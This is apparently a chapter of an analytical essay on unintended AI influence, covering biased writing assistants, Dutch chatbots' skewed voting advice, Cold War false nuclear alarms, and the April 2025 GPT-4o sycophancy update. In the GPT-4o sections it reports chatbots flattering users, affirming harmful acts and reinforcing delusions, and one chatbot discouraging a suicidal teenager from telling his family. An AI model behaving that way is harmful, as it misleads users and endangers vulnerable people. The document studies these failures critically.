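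When everyone is equally stubborn, and everyone's total influence on others is the same, the long-run shift in the average equals the one-pass shift multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With the other numbers unchanged, the result depends heavily on stubbornness:

| Weight on the initial view (λ) | Multiplier | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.6 | 0.697 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.586 |
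| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.527 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.507 |

In this example the network amplifies the lean only if people give their initial view less than about 47% of the weight. Above that, they mostly ignore their neighbours, and the network dampens the lean.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on the real connections among about 81,000 Twitter users, replacing the simple formula with Gemma's measured pattern of edits. For posts on abortion, with 60% of the users relying on the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-pass shift. This amplification was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the side with slightly fewer supporters. Nobody has observed such amplification among real people. The figure is also a ratio, so if the one-pass shift is tiny, it can be large even when opinion moves only a little.

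### Whether people would notice

A writing assistant's lean can spread only if people publish the text it gives them. Röttger and colleagues tested this with 1,501 British adults, who each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating of the proposal. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those changes were minor. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better. They might have read more carefully if the text were going to be published under their own names.

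The distortion in this experiment differed from the one that Tsirtsis and colleagues found. AI-assisted writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, to 10,017 readers who didn't know that AI was involved. Making supporters sound keener and opponents more hostile may not change the average, but it makes the two sides seem further apart than they are. This is another case where errors cancel in the average but remain in the individual texts.

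Röttger and colleagues think the models write this way because their developers train them to produce text that human raters like, and raters may like confidence. If so, training favored the confident style because it appealed to raters, and its effect on people who later read political posts played no part. The AI-written text still influenced readers. In a follow-up experiment with 7,996 people, AI-written paragraphs moved readers about 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale towards the position argued for than human-written ones did. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had most distorted the impression of the writer.

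None of this shows how an assistant affects its user's opinions. In the model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, the assistant has no direct effect on those opinions, and people change their minds only by reading what others have posted. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in all and found that a biased assistant also shifts the writer's own views. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

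In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided. Others had an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to favour testing. It suggested about 24 words at a time as they typed, and they could press tab to accept a suggestion. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. People with the slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point more in favour of testing, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift. About 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too.

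The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, to track how each person's views changed. The participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, the views of people who used the assistant moved towards its position, while the views of people who wrote unaided did not move.

Few participants realised what had happened. About three-quarters of those with AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither warning participants about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The result fits with an earlier experiment by some of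 the same researchers, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). Participants in that experiment wrote about whether social media is good for society, and those with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023).

The researchers chose the bias in all of these experiments, so the results show how susceptible people are, not how biased ordinary assistants are. Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 equals 0.125 on the network model's scale from 0 to 1. It would be a mistake to use that number in the model as the effect of everyday autocomplete, because an assistant that argues for one side in every suggestion is far more one-sided than an editor that makes a post slightly warmer about gun control. The milder lean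 could have almost no effect on users.

Röttger and colleagues also found that warning writers about distortions had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred the AI's text. This is more worrying for unrequested leans, which are presumably even harder to notice. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't clearly help either. Generating several versions and choosing the one predicted to distort the writer's position least cut the exaggeration by about half, but writers then preferred the AI's text in 49% of cases, down from 59%, so a company that used this fix would be offering a product its customers liked less.

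### How far opinion would move

Evidence from writing assistants suggests that unaimed errors can lean in one direction, but it is much weaker evidence that they could cause a catastrophe. Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That may be right for a very close election, but a half-point change in a survey is not the same as a changed vote. For the lean to lead to disaster, opinion would have to move a long way and stay there, and there are several obstacles to that.

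Stubbornness is the most obvious factor. People have probably held their views on abortion or the death penalty for years, and at a stubbornness of λ = 0.8, the simulated population's opinions barely change. The danger seems greater for questions that are new to people, such as how schools should use AI, because they have no settled view.

If only some people in the example use the AI, and everyone hears from everyone equally, the shift is smaller but still amplified. The average opinion settles at 0.558 when 60% use the AI and at 0.512 when 10% do. In both cases, the long-run shift is more than three times the average one-pass shift. Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated people who used the AI less as their views became stronger. The average moved further in the AI's direction, although one might expect the reduced use to protect opinion.

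People also hear from sources that no assistant has edited, but the model leaves these out. Suppose everyone in the example gives 20% of the weight to their initial view, 20% to a newspaper and 60% to their neighbours. If the newspaper takes a position of 0.5, the average settles at 0.539 instead of 0.586. If the newspaper leans slightly the opposite way from the assistant, at 0.4, the average settles at 0.496, almost exactly where it began. Without the assistant, the newspaper would have brought the average down to 0.45, so the two leans roughly offset each other. A rival writing assistant could offset the first one's lean only if it leaned differently, and on several topics the nine AI models leaned the same way.

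Companies also sometimes withdraw AI features, as LinkedIn did with a tool for improving posts that it had offered for more than two years. If the AI is removed from the example after the average has reached 0.586, the average drifts back to 0.5, because everyone still gives weight to their original view. By this reasoning, the damage from a lean is temporary, and a company can still undo it even if it finds the lean late.

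That recovery depends on people keeping their initial views, and the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they do. Writing with an assistant may change the views people start with the next time they write. Suppose the population in the example comes to treat 0.586 as its initial view. The same process then takes the average to 0.647, and after five such cycles it stands at 0.744, close to the AI's neutral point of 0.8. Removing the AI would then leave the average where it was, because people would be stubborn about views they had acquired from the AI. This would not happen if the effect on a writer wore off within a day. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so they don't show how long the change lasts.

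## Chatbots' voting advice before the Dutch election of 2025

Polishing someone's post can affect an election only by changing readers' opinions, but a chatbot can also tell voters directly which party to choose. On 21 October 2025, eight days before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to ask chatbots for voting advice. It had tested four chatbots and found that they favoured the same two parties. These were ordinary products, unlike the writing assistants in the experiments on attitude change, where researchers had given the assistants a slant.

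### Two parties out of fifteen

Many Dutch voters use online guides such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which ask about 30 policy questions and compare the answers with the parties' positions. The authority used these guides to build 200 profiles of typical voters for each party in parliament. According to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), it then asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat for voting advice based on each profile. Parliament had 15 parties, so if a chatbot matched every profile correctly, any two parties would together be its first choice in about 13% of cases.

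According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' own announcement, *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots' first choice in over 56% of cases was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot the figure was above 80%. If all four chatbots gave the same number of answers, the other three must have averaged about 48%, so the result doesn't come from one chatbot alone. The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA) or the farmers' party BBB first, even when a profile matched that party's views exactly.

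If the chatbots always recognised the two favoured parties' own supporters, these figures imply that they sent about 49% of other parties' supporters to the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA. The two parties' own supporters made up 13% of the profiles, so the remaining 43 percentage points must have come from the other 87%. If the chatbots sometimes failed to recognise the two parties' own supporters, the share was higher.

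Forecasters expected both parties to win the most seats, but poll averages gave them only a little over a third of the seats combined. A chatbot that ignored the profiles and picked parties at random in proportion to their support would have named these two less often than the real chatbots did.

The authority's project manager, Joost van der Burgt, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on each side "kind of sucked up all the votes" there. A chatbot could do this by always giving the most likely answer. In an invented example, 40% of the people with a certain set of left-wing views support GroenLinks-PvdA, and three other parties have 20% each. A chatbot that always names the most likely party would recommend GroenLinks-PvdA to all of them, and its advice would be wrong for 60%.

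The chatbots ranked the PVV first in about 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA first in about 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). They directed supporters of the parties in between both left and right. An audit that only checked for a left or right lean might have found little wrong, since the two errors would roughly cancel.

### The authority's explanation

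The authority emphasised that the chatbots were not deliberately biased, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. It blamed the way chatbots work, particularly their reliance on unverifiable training data and on web pages that may be wrong or out of date. Van der Burgt added that a chatbot may pick whichever party seems a "safe choice" for a user's side of politics, and may fail to distinguish parties that agree on most issues.

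That explanation does not account for at least one result. The chatbots also surprisingly often recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage. Van der Burgt acknowledged that outsiders cannot work out why a chatbot gives a particular answer.

The test also could not prove that nobody intended the bias, because it measured only the chatbots' answers, and a deliberate bias could have produced the same ones. But the bias was much more likely unintended. The chatbots came from four competing companies, and anyone who wanted to help Wilders would hardly have promoted his main left-wing opponents as well. Nothing in the results suggests that the chatbots chose their answers to influence the election, which steering would require.

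Some of the advice is also defensible. A voter may reasonably prefer a large party that shares most of her views to a small one that shares them all. This mattered in 2025 because all the major parties had ruled out an alliance with the PVV, so the runner-up was likely to supply the prime minister. But someone who asks for the closest match should at least learn that other factors affect the advice.

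Which parties chatbots favour also seems to depend on how the question is asked. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* describes another test that month, in which Grok usually recommended the conservative-liberal VVD, and ChatGPT recommended the progressive-liberal D66 because of its experience in government. The 56% figure is good evidence that chatbots give distorted advice, but the rate in ordinary users' conversations may have been different.

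### How many votes the bias could have moved

No one counted how many people changed their vote on a chatbot's advice. A rough estimate is still possible, if the assumptions are clear.

1. About 10.6 million people voted.
2. In a survey published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice. The figure was 8.4% for those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% for those aged 55 and over. Weighted by each group's rough share of the adult population, this comes to about 10%, or 1.06 million voters. The assumption is that everyone who called it likely actually asked, and that they voted at the same rate as everyone else.
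3. The two favoured parties received about 30% of the vote. Assume that the other 70% of the people who asked, about 742,000, had views closer to some other party.
4. Assume that the chatbots misdirected 49% of them, as in the authority's test. That makes 364,000 people.
5. Assume that 10% of those people followed the advice and would otherwise have voted for another party. The two favoured parties then gained about 36,000 votes.

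The last assumption is the weakest, because the 10% is a guess. The second may be too low, since about another 14% of adults said they might ask AI. The table shows how the number of moved votes changes with both assumptions.

| Misdirected people who follow the advice | If 10% of voters ask | If 24% of voters ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,600 | 8,700 |
| 5% | 18,000 | 44,000 |
| 10% | 36,000 | 87,000 |
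| 25% | 91,000 | 218,000 |

The Dutch parliament has 150 seats, so each represents about 71,000 votes. The middle estimate of 36,000 votes equals about half a seat. The largest, 218,000, equals about three seats, or 2% of the vote. It is a generous upper limit because it would be reached only if everyone who said they might ask a chatbot did so, and a quarter of those misdirected changed their vote without checking a guide or manifesto that would have pointed to another party.

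### Why the result doesn't settle it

D66 finished first, fewer than 30,000 votes ahead of the PVV, and both parties won 26 seats. GroenLinks-PvdA won 20, fewer than the polls had suggested. The CDA, which the chatbots had almost never recommended, rose from 5 seats to 18.

The election result doesn't show whether the advice had an effect, because nobody knows what would have happened without chatbots. The favoured parties did badly, and the CDA, one of the neglected parties, gained 13 seats. But it gained them for reasons that had little to do with AI, and a loss of half a seat would not be noticeable in a swing that large. A PVV win would have been equally weak evidence of an effect, because the party was already leading the polls.

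If the middle estimate of 36,000 votes is right, and those votes were split between the favoured parties in the same proportions as the advice, the PVV gained about 20,000 of them. If the other parties lost votes in proportion to their size, D66 lost about 9,000. The chatbots would then have cut D66's lead by about 29,000 votes, about as much as the lead that remained. So an unintended bias might have come close to changing which party finished first.

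But that would probably not have changed who governed. If the PVV had finished narrowly ahead, the other major parties would still have refused to work with it, and D66 would have come second, since the third-place VVD was more than 250,000 votes behind. The same bias would have been much more dangerous in a country where a party can win power by narrowly finishing first.

An experiment could reveal more about the chatbots' effect than the election result can. Under the middle assumptions, the two parties' combined share rises by only 0.34 percentage points nationally, but by 3.4 points among voters who ask a chatbot for advice. Researchers could randomly assign undecided voters to consult a chatbot or not, then compare their votes. With about 2,800 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.4-point difference. However, sending real voters to a chatbot known to be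 biased would be hard to justify, and a study of hypothetical votes would be less convincing. The bias was large, easy to measure and shared by competing products, but its effect on the election remains unknown.

### Later tests and what providers changed

The authority ran another test before the municipal elections of March 2026, this time with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot. When they named a first choice, it was a local party in only 1% of cases, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP*. Local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous municipal elections. The authority thought the training data probably contained relatively little about these parties, so the chatbots could "unintentionally" put them at a disadvantage.

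This bias is simpler than the one in 2025, because it takes votes from the same kind of party everywhere. If 10% of voters still asked a chatbot for advice, 1,000 would do so in a town where 10,000 people vote, and about 360 of them would naturally support a local party. If the chatbot recommended a national party to nearly all of those 360 and 10% followed the advice, local parties would lose about 35 votes. That would rarely decide a council seat, but the same loss would recur in many towns.

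Outside the Netherlands, the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reported that popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, tended to favour certain Danish parties when users asked how to vote.

In October 2025, the Dutch authority called on providers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. Five months later, the chatbots in its municipal election test declined only 7% of requests for such advice, according to Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies*. Chatbots can be made to decline, since Microsoft's Copilot gave no voting advice in the test that IO+ described. The Dutch interior ministry held talks with Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because of the authority's first study. The ministry's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), a letter to parliament that March, mentioned no resulting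 change to the companies' products.

One much smaller provider, keus.nl, did take its site offline. The website used Claude to generate local voting guides, and local media had reported that AI guides of this kind were recommending parties that did not exist. Its maker called the site an interesting experiment that still had too many flaws.

Refusing to advise has a drawback. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot about politics and to feel better informed afterwards. He would let people ask about parties but not for a recommendation. The German service Wahl.Chat similarly answers from party manifestos and tells users when a manifesto doesn't address their question. This design would probably remove much of the bias towards famous parties, though Wahl.Chat's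 developer, Michel Schimpf, conceded that determined users could still get it to give biased answers.

The Dutch authority wants AI systems that give voting advice to meet the EU AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy and consistency. The EU has since postponed those requirements to December 2027 (The National Law Review, July 2026). In a written reply to a member of parliament, the interior minister said that no Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable AI voting guides (Bikker and Heerma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*).

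The government has moved faster against deliberate influence than on AI voting advice. In the ministry's letter of July 2026, the minister announced legislation and a new organisation to detect covert foreign campaigns, although research on the municipal elections had found no evidence of large-scale or decisive foreign influence on the result. He was still studying what role the government should have regarding AI voting advice.

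## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

It is still unclear why the chatbots in the Dutch tests favoured two parties, but the origin of another bias, sycophancy, is much better documented. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users so heavily.

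Training had rewarded replies that users liked, so the flattery was not an accident like the misprint in the library's leaflet. But the flattery sometimes encouraged delusions or reckless decisions. Nobody had rewarded replies for doing that, so nothing was steering the model toward this harm.

### What the update changed

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI admitted in a short post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

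OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. It gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Among other things, the signals measure whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations.

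Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total score, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight towards what users like could therefore pass separate tests and still produce a model that flatters when combined.

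### Why the tests did not stop it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version liked it. Users were also more likely to come back to this version daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

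None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it measured much the same thing that the new signal had rewarded, which was what users liked. A model that had learned to flatter would therefore do well on the test if users liked flattery.

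Human testers came closer to finding the problem. OpenAI acknowledged that some of its experts thought the model "felt" slightly off, but said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. The accounts differ on how clearly the staff saw the problem, but both say OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

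### The same flaw in every conversation

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". Other replies were more disturbing. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them.

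By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the same default personality for all of them. Some human advisers flatter and others are too harsh, and a change in one affects only that adviser's clients. OpenAI changed ChatGPT for nearly all its users in two days. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, were among the most vulnerable to constant validation. If ChatGPT's users resembled the population, that would be 25 to 75 million people.

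A single training run made flattering replies more likely everywhere, so it didn't take a run of bad luck for every user to get a flattering model. The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ for the mental-health chatbot depended on errors being independent. The incident doesn't refute the theorem, because Scientist AI's rules would have forbidden that training run, but it is a real example of errors with a shared cause.

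### Approval was selected, and delusions were not

If users had preferred blunt criticism, the same training would have made ChatGPT blunter. So the update steered towards users' approval under the definition of steering, just as the pharmacy's chatbot steered towards sales.

If flattery had cured delusions instead of reinforcing them, the training would still have rewarded it, and OpenAI would have released the same model. The effect on delusions played no part in why the model flattered people, so that effect was undirected. The harm from combining the two medicines sold by the pharmacy's chatbot is also undirected, because training on sales would reward selling the second box just as much if the two were harmless together.

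Bengio and colleagues propose a test for intention that supports the same conclusion. They argue that intention is hard to observe, but can be recognised when a system reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never reach. Winning approval on nearly any subject, from bad business plans to messages from spirits, comes closer to meeting this test than reinforcing delusions, which happened to a small minority of users and depended heavily on the user.

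People who think AI influence is dangerous only when it is aimed can therefore cite this case as support. The flattery arose because OpenAI rewarded its model for pleasing people, and consequence-invariant training would have ruled out both training on users' ratings and choosing a version by A/B test. Bengio and colleagues themselves cite sycophancy as a current example of misalignment.

Their opponents can reply that the aim was harmless on its face, and that a search of GPT-4o for a goal of driving people mad would have found nothing. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's second post-mortem to the report after a service outage and called the incident "an AI personality bug". Removing the reward for approval would remove only one source of such replies. A chatbot that had only learned to imitate a self-help forum, where members encourage one another whatever they post,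 might validate a delusion just as readily.

The first side is right about the cause. But the claim that only aimed influence is dangerous helps with safety only if people can see the danger by looking at a system's aim. A reward for thumbs-up ratings doesn't look dangerous, so someone has to work out what other effects pleasing people will have on them.

Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The fact that some people at OpenAI foresaw harm matters a great deal for who is responsible, but foreseeing a harm is different from selecting for it.

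### What agreement does to ordinary users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported an experiment that measured both the appeal of sycophancy and its side effects. They first tested how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, and included GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as ChatGPT's default by the time of publication.

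On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases and the models were 48 points higher, which would put them at about 87%. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On a third set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

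In one of the Reddit cases, described by The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked if that was wrong. The top-voted human answer was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those whose chatbot agreed with them rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.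 The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

Across the experiments, participants also rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and participants in the live chat were 13% more likely to say they would come back. A company that trains on ratings or selects for return visits would favour such replies, even without measuring how they affect users' quarrels.

The experiments compared agreement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. The researchers also measured intentions immediately after one interaction, so the results don't show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

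Sycophancy would also be hard to find in an audit for political or other leans, because it reinforces whatever views people already hold. If a husband and wife each describe the same quarrel to ChatGPT, it may tell both that they are right. The two errors average to zero, but the quarrel gets worse. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read or heard criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose AI had agreed with them. If both spouses behaved like the participants, independently of each other, sycophancy would raise the chance that neither apologised or admitted fault from about 6% to 25%.

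A change of tone wouldn't fix this. Cheng and colleagues tested warm and neutral replies, and both had about the same effect on participants' judgement. The April update's flattery was easy to notice because its replies gushed. A calmer model that agreed just as often might have had similar effects and drawn few complaints. Knowing about the flattery may not help much either. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a 1997 experiment in which a computer praised people who knew that its praise had nothing to do with their performance. They still felt better about themselves and rated their own performance higher than people who got generic feedback.

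### How much serious harm there was

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The chatbot told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, talked to it about suicide. It periodically suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family. Raine died by suicide in April 2025.

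Much of this can't be due to the update of 25 April. Raine had begun these conversations in March, when OpenAI's leaders were already receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. The rollback didn't end the sycophancy, because it restored a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, implied that this version was also too sycophantic when he wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been. The flagrant flattery lasted about five days, but a milder form continued until August, when OpenAI made the less validating GPT-5 the default.

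The fifty cases that journalists found are a minimum, and the total is unknown. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives much larger figures, but it uses a different measure, an estimate of how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
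|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These numbers don't measure harm that ChatGPT caused. In any group of 800 million people, many would be psychotic or suicidal in a given week even if chatbots didn't exist, and some of those who use one would mention it. The conversation may have helped some of them. The estimates also date from after the switch to GPT-5, so they describe users of a less sycophantic model. The rows can't be added, because the same person may appear in more than one.

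The conditions are also so rare that a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate. OpenAI warns that its detection method produces some false positives. If it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, and OpenAI had not corrected for this, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. Missed cases would have the opposite effect and lower the count.

Researchers would need to compare similar people who used more and less sycophantic versions to find out how many crises sycophancy caused. A large enough A/B test could do this. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a normal week, and a sycophantic version raises that by a tenth, to 0.077%. Among 500 million users, that would be 35,000 more people. A test would need about 2.4 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and somebody would have to look for these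 signs. OpenAI's test in April 2025 involved a "small number" of users, and the company was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

Comparing heavy and light users is easier but less conclusive. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have talked to ChatGPT more.

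By late November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one from Raine's parents. After they sued in August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Unlike the population estimates, a lawsuit like this concerns what the chatbot contributed to one death, and a transcript can be good evidence of that even when nobody knows how many similar deaths there were.

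The difficulty with long conversations is also like the flaw imagined earlier in a Scientist AI Predictor, which judged each reply on its own and missed harm that built up over weeks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose lab helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems but unable to detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. In a 2026 post about new methods for tracking such patterns, OpenAI still called recognising risk that emerges only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

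## One wrong output with extreme consequences

The harm from sycophancy built up over many conversations, but a single wrong message could contribute to a disaster if it reached the wrong people. The Scientist AI argument doesn't cover such cases, because it applies only to harms that need many mistakes or very large ones. In well-documented cases during the Cold War, computers in the United States and the Soviet Union reported nuclear attacks that weren't happening. The computers only passed on information, and nothing in them chose a report for its effect, but a false report might still have led someone to start a nuclear war.

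### False reports of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays, according to the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Early press reports had blamed someone for loading a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

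NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. The alert ended because neither radars nor satellites showed any sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was reportedly a minute away from calling Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. This well-known story comes second-hand from the memoir of Robert Gates, a former colleague, and its missile counts (250, then 2,200) don't match the number on the screens.

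A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly tested its lines to other command posts by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Early on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US nuclear bombers, showed 2 missiles launched from submarines, then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the Secretary of Defense to President Carter, reports that SAC's display then showed 2,020 missiles, and one at the Pentagon showed 200, then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

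A report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), found that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. It still took 33 minutes to end the alert, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. On 6 June the error recurred while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault. A software change that should have caught the error failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

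On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported one American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker south of Moscow that checked the system's warnings. He decided the alarm was false, reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensors, where it resembled the glow of rocket exhaust. They inferred this from the positions of the sun and the satellite, so the explanation is likely but not established.

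### What stood between the reports and a war

At least three levels of command were above Petrov, though popular accounts credit him with saving the world. Soviet forces planned to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, not to fire on a warning alone. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been "close to unleashing nuclear war" in June 1980.

The record of ordinary alarms supports the senators. Between January 1979 and June 1980, US duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and adjustments, and 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four incidents led to a higher-level threat assessment, and one of those involved real missiles that Soviet troops had launched in training. Officers never called the final type of conference, which would have included the president.

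Those who believe that catastrophe takes many mistakes can therefore cite these cases as support. The chip made one error, but a war would have required further errors by people at several command posts. This is a good reply, but it means the safety argument also has to cover the people and institutions that received the report, because everything after the chip's error depended on their reliability.

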